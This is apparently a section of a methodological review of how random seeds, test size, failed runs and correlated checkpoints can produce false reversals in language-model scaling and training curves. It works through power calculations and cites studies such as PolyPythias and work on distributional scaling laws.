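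One of its early applications shows why both kinds of resampling matter. Sellam and colleagues wanted to weaken the association between pronouns and occupations in BERT by training it on sentences with the genders swapped. They compared briefly training finished models on the swapped text with training new models on it from scratch. The average bias score was 0.256 with the brief training and 0.192 with training from scratch. When they resampled only the 25 seeds, the p-value for this difference was 0.005. When they resampled only the 60 occupations in the test, it was 0.053. When they resampled both, it was 0.132, so the difference was compatible with chance.

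The seed also affected the bias score far more than it affected accuracy. Among the original models, accuracy on the same test was 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, but the bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Steady accuracy across seeds therefore doesn't show that one model is enough to measure bias.

The Multi-Bootstrap needs a reasonable number of seeds. With only three, it underestimates the seed error by nearly a fifth on average, and one resample in nine consists of the same run three times. MultiBERTs also contains only one size of one older kind of model, so it isn't enough on its own to test a claim about scale.

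PolyPythias can be used to test such a claim. For each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), van der Wal and colleagues added nine new runs to the existing Pythia run, making ten seeds per size, and released about 7,000 new checkpoints. On tasks where the models did better than guessing, larger models consistently beat smaller ones. But there was a reversal during training, when accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except the largest, and fell most in the smallest models. Since the curves show the median of ten seeds, one unlucky run cannot explain the drop. Van der Wal and colleagues connect it to earlier work on "saturation," in which a small model's internal representations have too few dimensions for its output layer.

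Runs with similar benchmark scores often gave different answers to the same questions. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of answers, with 0 meaning the agreement expected by chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5 between runs that differed only in their seed.

Two of the fifty runs were outliers, which van der Wal and colleagues define as runs scoring more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on some task. Both had 410 million parameters, and both showed spikes in their training loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. Statistics of their weights drifted from those of the other runs long before their scores fell. But these statistics could not reliably predict a run's final score until about step 120,000 of 143,000, too late to save much computing. The two-standard-deviation rule can miss failures, because bad runs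 inflate the standard deviation. If two of ten runs fell equally far below eight identical ones, neither would be more than two standard deviations from the average.

Training a single model of this size would have carried a one-in-five chance of getting a bad one. Separately, an average may not mean much when runs fall into two clusters. The suite's main limits are that it stops at 410 million parameters and that every model scores at chance on four of its eight main tasks.

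### Which benchmarks are stable

The best evidence at a larger scale comes from Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024). In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, they trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. The runs differed only in their initial weights and used the same text in the same order. The table gives the average score at the end of training and the standard deviation between seeds, averaged over 21 checkpoints.

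| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | Seed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 |
| MMLU, model scores the text of each answer | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.41 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.41 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 42.7 | 0.45 |
| MMLU, model picks a letter | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 |
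| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 |

Scores vary most between seeds on small tests, but the test's format also matters. MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, has less than half as much seed noise when the model scores the text of each answer as when it picks a letter. The models could not do the letter version at this stage of training, and their average of 25.9% is about what guessing would produce. GSM8K scores vary little only because they are all close to zero.

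In most rows, seed noise is smaller than item noise. On ARC Challenge, the standard error from sampling questions is about 1.4 points, compared with 0.8 between seeds. Madaan and colleagues conclude that developers who know the seed noise can act on differences smaller than the usual error bar. That works for choosing between two recipes on a fixed test, but not for claims about the wider pool of questions.

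The BLINK example assumed a seed standard deviation of 2 points. PIQA and another test with about as many questions as BLINK have values of 0.4 to 0.6 here. If BLINK's were 0.5, the gap between the two Molmo models would be 2.2 standard errors instead of 1.3, and the p-value would drop from 0.2 to about 0.03. That would change the conclusion, but the 0.5 is based on text-only models that had no later tuning.

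Other experiments found more noise. Allen-Zhu (2025) reports in *Physics of Language Models* that when models with 1.3 billion parameters are trained on 100 billion tokens, a common scale for university research, changing the initial weights or data order can swing accuracy by 2 to 4 points. He warns that published gains of 2 points often come from this variation alone. These figures may not conflict with the table. The best and worst of ten runs are typically about three standard deviations apart, so swings of this size would fit a standard deviation of around 1 point. Allen-Zhu prefers to compare designs on synthetic tasks with unlimited data, each testing a single skill. That is a good way to compare architectures, but it can't measure the seed noise on a real benchmark where someone has claimed a decline.

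The Greek study had the most noise. Three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on its 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Much of the variation was in how the models formatted their answers, with 10%, 41% and 3% of responses lacking the requested final line. In the same three runs, the language of the reasoning did not change, and its typical length varied only between 132 and 152 words. Because noise can differ this much between measures, researchers have to measure it for the particular score in dispute.

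Tasks on which models are guessing can produce very large false reversals. On WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to, Pythia's score falls from 56.7% at 410 million parameters to 36.5% at 1 billion. A test that accounts only for item noise gives p = 0.003 for this 20-point drop. But five of the eight model sizes score exactly 36.5%, as they would if they gave the same answer to every question. All eight score 36.5% when the prompt includes five worked examples. Van der Wal and colleagues also found that none of their models beat guessing on this task, so the drop is probably a change from one way of guessing to another.

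Madaan and colleagues also tried a continuous score, the probability that a model assigns to an answer. Its ratio of average to standard deviation was often much higher than that of accuracy, about eight times as high on ARC Challenge. However, a model that guessed would get most of that average. If we measure both scores from the chance level, the continuous score's ratio is only about one and a half times that of accuracy on ARC Challenge, and accuracy has the higher ratio on HellaSwag. Continuous scores are worth reporting, but it is still necessary to train with several seeds.

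### How much of seed noise comes from the test

Some of the variation between seeds would disappear with a larger test set. Jordan trained 60,000 small image classifiers with one recipe, and the best and worst differed by 1.4 points on 10,000 test images. But when Jordan split the images into two halves, the quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. This suggests that almost no seeds were better than others overall. Each run got different images wrong, and the totals differed by chance.

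This part can be estimated from the answers to individual questions. Let V be the variance of the overall score between runs, and let pᵢ be the share of runs that answer question i correctly. Leaving out a factor of n/(n − 1), which hardly matters on a long test, Jordan's estimate is

**true seed variance = V − [p₁(1 − p₁) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)] / n²**

The subtracted term is the variance the score would have if a run's errors on different questions were independent. Subtracting it reduced the standard deviation for the image classifiers from 0.15 points to 0.03.

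Ordinary item noise already includes the term that the correction subtracts, so adding the raw seed variance to it, as in the BLINK example, counts that term twice and makes the error bar somewhat too wide. The correction may be small for language models, though. When Jordan trained for 4 passes through the data instead of 64, nearly all of the variation was real (0.52 points out of 0.56). Language models often see most of their text only about once, so they may be closer to the 4-pass case.

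### How many seeds a comparison needs

Suppose that n₁ runs of the smaller model have a standard deviation of s₁ and n₂ runs of the larger one have a standard deviation of s₂. The standard error of the difference between their average scores is

**√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)**

With three runs per size and a standard deviation of 1.5 points at both sizes, the standard error of the gap between the two averages is √(0.75 + 0.75), or 1.22 points. If we knew the standard deviation exactly, a gap of 1.96 standard errors, or 2.4 points, would be significant. But we estimated it from six runs, and our estimate may be too low by chance. Student's t distribution allows for this with a larger multiplier, which is 2.78 for four degrees of freedom (six runs minus two estimated averages). The gap must therefore be at least 3.4 points to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

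| Runs per size | Smallest significant gap | True gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 points | 8.5 points |
| 3 | 3.4 points | 4.6 points |
| 5 | 2.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 25 | 0.9 points | 1.2 points |

Adding the third run helps most, because it nearly halves the gap required. The required gaps scale with the noise. With the standard deviations that Madaan and colleagues found, three runs per model could establish a gap as small as 0.5 points on HellaSwag, but on COPA the gap would have to be at least 4.9 points. The calculation treats the questions as fixed and assumes that scores follow a bell curve with a similar spread at both model sizes.

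Pairing the three runs at one size with the three at another, just because their seed numbers match, would raise the required gap from 3.4 points to 5.3. Three differences leave only two degrees of freedom, and pairing unrelated runs doesn't reduce the noise to compensate. Using data from more sizes in the same family can lower the required gap. If four sizes have three runs each and similar noise, pooling all twelve runs to estimate the standard deviation gives eight degrees of freedom, and a gap of 2.8 points between any two sizes chosen in advance is enough.

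To plan an experiment, we turn the calculation around. Let σ be the seed standard deviation and Δ the smallest true difference worth detecting. The number of runs needed for each model is about

**n = 2 × [(1.96 + z)σ/Δ]²**

where z is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference and 1.28 for a 90% chance. Halving Δ quadruples n. The Greek study applies this formula to its own results, with σ = 4.4 and a 90% chance of detection. Its largest effect was 6.3 points, for which n = 2 × (3.24 × 4.4/6.3)² = 10.2, or 11 runs per arm. For an effect of 3.2 points, n is 39.7, or 40 runs. (The formula ignores the t correction, which adds about one run.) The team could afford neither.

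Even these numbers are uncertain, because three runs are too few to estimate σ precisely. The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for σ. Detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take 3 runs per arm if σ were at the lower end of that interval, and about 400 if it were at the upper end. Ten runs would narrow the interval to roughly 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, which is precise enough for planning.

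Even three seeds can show that a result depends on luck. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, tested a technique in which a model first trains briefly on an artificial language of matching brackets. An earlier experiment had found that this reduced the training text needed by a third, but at its largest model size that figure came from a single run. Riazhskykh and colleagues trained their smallest models in 48 setups, covering six natural languages, with three seeds each. The technique helped with all three seeds in 20 setups and hurt with all three in 6. In the other 22, it helped with some seeds and hurt with others, so a single run could have shown either result. If the technique did nothing, about 6 setups would show three gains and 6 would show three losses, so it probably does help in some cases, especially in English, where 7 of the 8 setups improved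 with every seed.

### The cost of repetition and the use of small models

Biderman and colleagues considered training Pythia with multiple seeds but decided that doing so rigorously would be "ruinously expensive", at an estimated cost of about $10 million for 25 seeds. Training all eight sizes once took 136,070 hours of processor time, more than half of it for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters. The three smallest sizes together took only 3%, so training all three with 25 seeds would take less processor time than training the full family a second time.

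When a large model takes more compute to train than a small one, it makes sense to train more copies of the small one. If seed noise is the same at both sizes, the most efficient number of small runs per large run is the square root of the ratio of large-run to small-run compute. Pythia's largest model took about five times as much compute as the one with 2.8 billion parameters, so the best plan would be a little over two small runs for every large one. Small runs can't fully replace large ones, because with a single large run, the standard error of the difference between sizes never drops below one seed standard deviation. When that standard deviation is 1.5 points, a comparison of one large run with ten small ones needs a gap of 3.6 points to stand out from seed noise, slightly more than a comparison of three with three. The large model's seed noise also has to be estimated from the small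 runs.

Replication across different setups can partly make up for single runs. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested the bracket technique on models of up to 7 billion parameters. They ran most configurations once and used three seeds for only two, both at 3 billion parameters. Their error bars come from checkpoints within a run, so they don't measure seed noise. But they made 12 comparisons, across three sizes and four mixtures of training text. The technique raised the average score by at least 0.6 points in 9 of them, and in 10 it beat a control model trained for the same number of extra steps on ordinary text. Twelve tosses of a fair coin would split 10 to 2 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 4% of the time. These results support a claim about the average effect, but they are much weaker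 evidence about any one size, which is often what a reversal claim is about.

It is harder to say whether noise measured in small models applies to large ones. There is some reason to think it does, since Madaan and colleagues found that the spread between seeds stayed fairly constant as their models improved, and they suggest that their estimates may hold for longer training. But both of the failed runs in PolyPythias occurred at its largest size, and the four smaller sizes showed no sign of the problem. In Jordan's fine-tuning experiments, the smaller version of BERT had little real variation between seeds, while the larger version had a lot. Noise in small models also can't be used to estimate the noise in larger models on tasks that the small ones can't do. When Madaan and colleagues trained a single model with 13 billion parameters, its score on the letter version of MMLU jumped at around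 800 billion tokens. If the timing of such a jump varies with the seed, scores near it could vary widely, while the scores of a small model that is still guessing would vary only by chance.

A wide spread among small models is therefore a good reason to distrust a single large run, but a narrow spread is weaker evidence that the large run is reliable. If the budget allows only one more run, it should usually be at the model size where the decline appeared. The Greek team did one additional training run with a different seed, and the result overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

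## Declines in the average caused by more failed training runs

The calculations in the last section assume that scores from repeated runs of a recipe follow a bell curve. On some tasks the scores are bimodal instead, with one cluster for runs that learned the task, another for runs that didn't, and few scores in between. The average can then fall as model size increases because a larger share of runs fail, even while the successful runs improve.

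Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, found a case of this by training small models hundreds of times. The 2026 revision, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, is the source of the earlier observation that a scaling curve can look smooth or sudden depending on the seed.

### Hundreds of runs at each size

In Zhao and colleagues' counting task, a model receives two numbers and has to write out every number from the first to the second. They trained the models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. For addition, they trained on sums of up to 35 digits and tested on sums of 40. An answer counted as correct only if every part was right. They used 250 seeds per model size for counting and 200 for addition. They enlarged the models either by adding layers (depth) or by adding attention heads to each layer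 (width). An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens to use in predicting the next one.

On addition, every run of the smallest models failed at the longer sums. At three layers, or at two heads per layer, some runs did very well while others still failed. Zhao and colleagues consider this the minimum capacity that the task requires. Above it, the share of successful runs grew gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high when success became more likely than failure. A single run usually scores close to the most common score, so a plot with one run per size will often show a jump too.

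To find the smoothest and most sudden curves, they used two measures from earlier work, linearity and breakthroughness. Both divide the overall rise in scores by a typical step between neighboring sizes. Linearity uses the root mean square of the steps, which one big jump inflates, while breakthroughness uses the root median square, which one big jump barely affects. Scores of 0, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90 give 3 on both measures. Scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.90 give 1.8 for linearity and 90 for breakthroughness.

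On the counting task, seed 93 gave the most sudden curve and seed 205 the most linear one. Sharing a seed number doesn't make a small model and a large one related, so each curve is one random draw at each model size. These two are the extremes among 250 curves, so they show that single-run curves can take either shape but not how often they do.

Two further experiments are closer to ordinary language. To get many runs cheaply, Zhao and colleagues took finished Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They report 80 of these reinitializations, and their appendix gives 20 per mixture for the larger model. When multiple-choice questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero on MMLU. At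 10%, the smaller models split into two groups. One group still did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All the larger models beat guessing at 10%. A researcher with only one small model would therefore have seen either a large or a modest improvement at the larger size, depending on which group the small model fell into.

The other experiment, with 80 seeds, trained models to turn statements into questions. The statement "The dog that can swim will bark" becomes "Will the dog that can swim bark?", which requires moving the main verb's auxiliary ("will"). A model that always moves the first auxiliary in the sentence would start with "can" instead. The training questions fit both rules, so only the test sentences show which rule a model has learned. Models with three layers clustered near 70% on the test, while some with six layers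 scored 0%, so a researcher who trained only one six-layer model could have mistaken an unlucky run for a collapse in performance.

### How more failures lower the average

Let p be the share of runs that succeed, m the average score of the successful runs, and f the average score of the failed ones. Then

**average score = p × m + (1 − p) × f**

Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if its accuracy was above 50%. As they widened the models at a fixed depth, p fell over a middle range of widths and pulled the average down, even though m kept rising. At the largest widths the group of failed runs disappeared and the average recovered, giving a U-shaped curve. Adding layers at a fixed width produced no such curve, so the reversal is an effect of width rather than of size in general. Zhao and colleagues compare their curve to the U-shaped curves on Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, but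 those have too few runs per size to show whether failed runs caused them.

Suppose that enlarging a model lowers the success rate from 60% to 40%, while the average score of the successful runs improves from 0.80 to 0.90. Failed runs score 0. The average over all runs falls from 0.48 to 0.36. The lower success rate accounts for a loss of 0.17, and the improvement in the successful runs offsets only 0.05 of that. With one run per size, an observer would see one of four outcomes: both runs succeed, both fail, only the smaller model's run succeeds, or only the larger model's run succeeds.

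| Smaller model | Larger model | Probability | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | Collapse from 0.80 to 0 |
| Fails | Succeeds | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | Leap from 0 to 0.90 |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% | Small gain, from 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Fails | Fails | 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% | No change, at 0 |

None of these results looks like the true average decline of 0.12. The most likely one is a collapse, which greatly exaggerates the decline, and the leap could be mistaken for emergence.

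A few extra runs would not help much. The standard deviation between runs is about 40 points at each size, compared with the 1.5 points assumed in the last section. It would take about 190 runs per size to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in the average. Detecting the fall in the success rate would take only about 100, because the improvement in the successful runs offsets part of the fall in the average but doesn't affect the success rate.

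### What to report

For each model size, the success rate and the average of the successful runs are more informative than the overall average, but they can still mislead. Suppose ten runs of a smaller model score 0.90 four times, 0.60 twice and 0 four times, while ten runs of a larger one score 0.90 four times and 0 six times. With a cutoff of 0.50, the success rate again falls from 60% to 40%, and the average of the successful runs again rises from 0.80 to 0.90. That average rises only because the larger model has no runs at 0.60, since the best runs of both models score 0.90.

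Readers therefore need the whole distribution of scores, as a histogram or a list of every run. The cutoff should fall in the empty region between the groups, if there is one, and researchers should check whether moving it changes the conclusion. The choice of cutoff depends on the task. Zhao and colleagues, for example, used 50% for counting but 20% for addition.

The success rate also needs an interval, which the Wilson formula gives with runs in place of questions. Six successes in ten runs give an interval from 31% to 83%, and four in ten give 17% to 69%, so ten runs per size are too few to establish the decline in the example. With 250 runs, a success rate of 60% has an interval from 54% to 66%.

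To check whether the scores really have more than one peak, a researcher can use the dip test, from Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*. For every possible score x, let F(x) be the share of runs that score x or less. The test finds the single-peaked distribution whose corresponding curve, G(x), comes closest to F(x). The dip is the largest vertical gap that remains:

**dip = minimum over single-peaked G of [maximum over x of |F(x) − G(x)|]**

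The p-value is the probability of a dip at least this large in a sample of the same size from a uniform distribution, in which every score in a range is equally likely. Hartigan and Hartigan chose the uniform distribution because, in large samples, it is the single-peaked distribution hardest to tell from one with several peaks. Maechler's *Package {diptest}* provides the test for the statistics language R.

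If every run has one of two exact scores, the dip is half the share of runs in the smaller group. In the example above, the smaller group contains 40% of the runs at both sizes, so the dip is 0.20 at both. The test can show that runs split into groups, but showing that more of them fail requires comparing success rates.

The test can also miss groups that overlap. In a simulation with 31,000 points drawn equally from two bell curves, *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* reports that the test usually became significant only when the centers were about 2.4 standard deviations apart. A non-significant result from ten runs is therefore very weak evidence that there is only one group. Another measure, the bimodality coefficient, uses a distribution's lopsidedness and tail weight, but it has no proper p-value. *Good things peak in pairs* recommends calculating both and inspecting the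 distribution by eye if they disagree.

### Can the scoring rule create the two groups?

Exact-match scores have a long history of producing misleading curves. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers had mistaken smooth progress for emergence because they used all-or-nothing scores. If a model gets each token right with probability q, and errors are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens entirely right with probability

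**accuracy = qᴸ**

As q, the chance of getting each token right, rises from 0.5 to 0.9, accuracy on five-token answers rises from 3% to 59%, with most of the gain near the end. The average number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line, from 2.5 to 0.5. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong, and the sudden jumps became smooth improvements. They also found that two all-or-nothing scores accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified by hand in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. They do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

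The same arithmetic could make one group of runs look like two. On a sequence of 60 items, per-item error rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% give accuracies of 94%, 55% and 5%. If error rates varied smoothly across seeds over a wide enough range, most seeds would still score close to 0 or 100%. The exact-match histograms alone can't rule this out.

Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced exact match with a continuous score. For each test sequence, they took the lowest probability that the model assigned to any correct token, because errors are rare and averaging over tokens would hide them. They then averaged these lowest probabilities over all sequences. The runs often still formed two groups. They repeated the check with loss, which grows as the probability of the correct token shrinks, and report a dip test with p below 0.001. On MMLU, the weak models also formed separate groups when measured by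 loss, which were not visible in accuracy.

This answers the metric objection well for addition, where the groups stayed distinct, but less decisively for counting, the task with the U-shaped trend. The losses of the failed counting runs were more spread out, and even in the most clearly split case they formed only a wide bump on the tail of the distribution. The split between successful and failed counting runs is probably not just an effect of scoring, but it is less sharp than the accuracy histograms suggest.

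In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that in the fully pretrained PolyPythias runs, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low for most of training and then jumped between neighboring checkpoints, at a different time for each seed. The jump coincided with changes in what some attention heads attended to. Copying the new attention patterns into the previous checkpoint recovered most of the later performance, which is hard to explain if the jump is an effect of the score alone.

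The shape of performance curves is also evidence against the metric account. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that performance on MMLU stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. The same threshold appeared when they scored the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy.

Continuous scores don't always change smoothly with scale either. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced part of the problem on multiple-choice tests to the probability that models assign to the wrong answers. A model may raise the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.25 and still lose the point if the probability of a wrong one rises from 0.15 to 0.30. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability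 of the right answer was strongly correlated with training compute for about 90% of the questions, but its probability relative to the listed alternatives was strongly correlated for only about 40%.

A split between successful and failed runs could come from the scoring rule or from chance in which runs learn the task. Repeating runs at one size and scoring them on a continuous scale can separate these explanations. The runs should merge into one group if the scoring rule creates the split, but a gap should remain if chance does. Both explanations can hold, since an exact-match score can exaggerate a real gap.

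### Whether such a decline is real

A decline caused by more failed runs is a real reversal for the recipe, because the average over seeds is lower at the larger size. But not every model gets worse, and in the first example a successful run of the larger model beats a successful run of the smaller one. It would be accurate to say that wider models fail to learn counting more often, but misleading to summarize this as "larger models are worse at counting".

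Which model size is the better choice depends on how many runs a developer can train. In the example, the expected score from a single run is 0.48 for the smaller model and 0.36 for the larger one. If the developer trains three runs and keeps the best, the smaller model is still ahead, at 0.75 to 0.71. With five runs, the larger model is ahead, at 0.83 to 0.79. If developers discard failed runs before release, released models could appear to improve steadily even though the recipe has become less reliable.

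Whether a run counts as failed also depends on how long it was trained. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same capability could appear early in one run and late in another, so some runs that look like failures may only be slow. It is worth continuing a few failed runs, or at least checking whether their loss is still falling, before attributing a decline to lost capability.

### Small models and partial retraining

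The evidence for a rising failure rate comes from very small models. Zhao and colleagues' counting models represented each token with at most 1,024 numbers, and researchers already knew that performance on sequences longer than those in training varies widely between seeds. The Qwen2.5 experiments used larger models but did not retrain them fully. All runs of one size started from the same pretrained weights except in the replaced layers, so the experiments may understate the variation between complete training runs. But replacing those layers destroyed an existing skill, which may have made failures more common. The smaller model had scored 39.5% on MMLU beforehand, and the new training did not fully restore its ability.

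In the PolyPythias runs, larger models failed less often. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated string, while all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. With only ten runs at each size, the failure rate could still be as high as 28%, by the Wilson interval. Baherwani and colleagues also judged success on a single example. When they tested several examples of the same task at 410 million parameters, they listed only seven runs that solved them all.

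A reversal did appear on an artificial task in which each output depended on a few of the inputs. A one-layer model learned it reliably, but models with eight or twelve layers failed to solve it within 10,000 steps. Three seeds per size are too few to tell whether success had become rare or impossible. Adding attention heads helped on this task but made counting worse over part of the range. These two results don't establish a general rule about which kind of growth makes training less reliable.

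The ten 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues trained showed no sign of a split this large on ordinary benchmarks. If just one of the ten had scored 20 points below the rest, the standard deviation would have been at least 6 points, but the largest in their results above was 2.15. However, if each run had a 10% chance of failing, a set of ten would still have no failures about a third of the time.

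## Checkpoint noise and what to do with one training run

Developers usually train a large model only once, so they can't see how often their recipe fails or how widely repeated runs would vary. They do have the checkpoints saved during training, which people use to support claims that a model got worse at a task as training went on, or that a larger model ended up worse than a smaller one.

Scores go up and down between checkpoints even while a model is learning. In the ten 7-billion-parameter runs that Madaan and colleagues trained, Kendall's correlation between a checkpoint's position in training and its score averaged 0.99 on HellaSwag but only 0.56 on COPA, which has 100 questions. A value of 0.56 means that in roughly 22% of pairs of checkpoints, the later one scored lower. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) followed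 seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters through nine kinds of task. Scores fluctuated throughout training on everything except machine translation, and larger models were not reliably steadier. Answers to many questions kept switching between right and wrong. For the largest model, the standard deviation of the multiple-choice score over the last fifth of the checkpoints was 2.9 points.

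### Declines during pretraining

Michaelov and Bergen ran the best-known search for declines of this kind. They tested eight sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training between 4 billion and 300 billion tokens. Ten of their twelve tasks had won the Inverse Scaling Prize. The other two were versions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model picks true answers over popular misconceptions. For each task, they regressed accuracy on the logarithm of model size, the logarithm of training tokens, and the interaction between the two, which shows whether larger models decline faster as training continues.

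The study found clear declines on five tasks: both versions of TruthfulQA, judging whether a bet was wise when its outcome was misleading, following an instruction to end a famous quote with the wrong word, and breaking a repeated pattern. On all five, performance declined faster in larger models.

On three more tasks, only the largest model or the two largest seemed to get worse. In one of these, Resisting Correction, a model must repeat a text exactly, even if it contains a spelling mistake or an altered quote. The 12-billion-parameter model had been among the best at this before its accuracy fell. In another, Redefine, a model must answer a question about a mathematical expression that has been given a new meaning, such as "5+15" treated as a string of characters. The regressions support neither decline. On Resisting Correction, accuracy rose with training overall (p < 0.001), and the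 interaction was not significant (p = 0.10). On Redefine, neither training (p = 0.56) nor the interaction (p = 0.21) had a significant effect. A straight-line model can easily miss a late fall at one size, so these results don't rule the declines out. But the evidence for them is the shape of one or two curves, and Michaelov and Bergen call it only possible evidence.

Even the five clear results are weaker evidence than their p-values suggest, because each regression treats 64 scores as independent observations when they come from only eight training runs. A more cautious analysis would calculate one slope per run and count how many are negative. If training had no effect and the runs were independent, all eight slopes would be negative with probability 1/256. Pythia's runs are not fully independent, though, because a stretch of their shared training text that hurts one model may hurt the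 others too.

With one run per size, Michaelov and Bergen can show that a particular model deteriorated, but they acknowledge that some of their models may have quirks that others of the same size would not share. Later experiments with several seeds only partly resolve this uncertainty. The PolyPythias runs confirmed a fall in performance in the middle of training, but on ordinary benchmarks and in models of at most 160 million parameters. Even the largest PolyPythias models are about thirty times smaller than the model that got worse at repeating quotes. The models that Madaan and colleagues trained are closer to it in size, but their benchmarks did not include Michaelov and Bergen's tasks.

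A second model family provides some support. McKenzie and colleagues followed a series of Anthropic models, with up to 52 billion parameters, through training. Models of every size got worse at the betting and pattern tasks. On quote repetition, the largest model's performance fell, recovered, and then fell again near the end of training. Performance on redefined mathematics more often improved, at least in the smaller models. On a logic task called Modus Tollens, the trend reversed several times at every size. McKenzie and colleagues suggest this happened because the correct answers were so unevenly divided between the options that small changes in a model could shift its accuracy a lot. If performance can reverse repeatedly within one run, a fall between two chosen checkpoints may be a poor guide to how performance will change with further training.

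### Why 100 checkpoints are not 100 observations

Neighboring checkpoints share almost all of their training, so their errors are alike. If one scores unusually low, the next probably will too. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, give the variance of an average over N correlated checkpoints. They derive it for errors in a model's weights, but the same formula applies to scores:

**variance of the average = (σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]**

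Here σ² is the variance of a single checkpoint and ρ is the average correlation between pairs of checkpoints. If ρ is zero, averaging 100 checkpoints divides the variance by 100. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between neighbors, 0.81 between checkpoints two apart, and so on. Then ρ is about 0.16, and the average of 100 checkpoints is only about as precise as the average of six independent ones. A regression that assumed independence would find a significant rise or fall well over half the time when there was no trend.

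Wang and colleagues argue that checkpoints saved billions of tokens apart are nearly independent, because correlation fades exponentially as training continues. They take this from optimization theory and do not measure it in their scores. Near-independence is plausible for fluctuations around a run's own path, but it can't hold for measurements of the recipe, because every checkpoint in a run shares the effect of the same seed. If seed noise and checkpoint noise have equal variances, even distant checkpoints from one run have a correlation of 0.5 as measurements of the recipe. By the formula, any number of checkpoints from that run then gives a less precise estimate of the recipe's score than two checkpoints from separate runs.

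For a claim about one run, block resampling can account for the correlation. The researcher fits a trend to the scores, subtracts it, and cuts what remains into blocks of consecutive checkpoints. Each block should be long enough that checkpoints at its two ends are barely correlated. The researcher then draws whole blocks at random, with replacement, and joins them into artificial curves that have realistic fluctuations but no trend. The p-value is the share of these curves with a slope at least as steep as the real one. The method needs a long run. Cutting 100 checkpoints into blocks of 20 leaves only five blocks, which is too few for a reliable result.

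For a claim about a recipe, each run should contribute one number. A researcher might decide in advance to compare the average score in the middle fifth of training with the average in the final fifth. If the average falls in each of five independent runs, the one-sided p-value is 1/32.

Researchers need to choose which two periods to compare before looking at the curve. Nishida and colleagues note that developers commonly select the checkpoint with the highest score. The highest of 30 independent checkpoint scores is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so later scores will usually look like a decline even if the model has stopped changing.

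### Learning rates and loss spikes

Some dips in a training curve are real but temporary. One cause is the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Developers usually raise it at the start, then hold it steady or lower it gradually, and finish at a low value. Scores tend to fluctuate more while the rate is high and improve as it falls.

Comparing checkpoints from different points in their learning-rate schedules can produce a false reversal. A model that is 500 billion tokens into a 1-trillion-token run may score lower than a finished model of the same size trained on only 400 billion, because the unfinished model's learning rate is still high. A fair test would first lower the rate in a copy of the unfinished model. Raising the rate again to continue training a finished model can also cause a dip, so a low score soon afterward is weak evidence of a lasting loss.

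In their bracket-language experiments, Yamaguchi and colleagues evaluated each main run at six points, from step 5,000 to step 10,000, and lowered the learning rate only over the last tenth of training. Five of the six checkpoints therefore come from the steady phase and one from the end of the decay. Since the models they compare follow the same schedule, this should not favor either one. But the average over the six checkpoints mostly describes unfinished models, and it would understate a difference that appears only once the rate falls.

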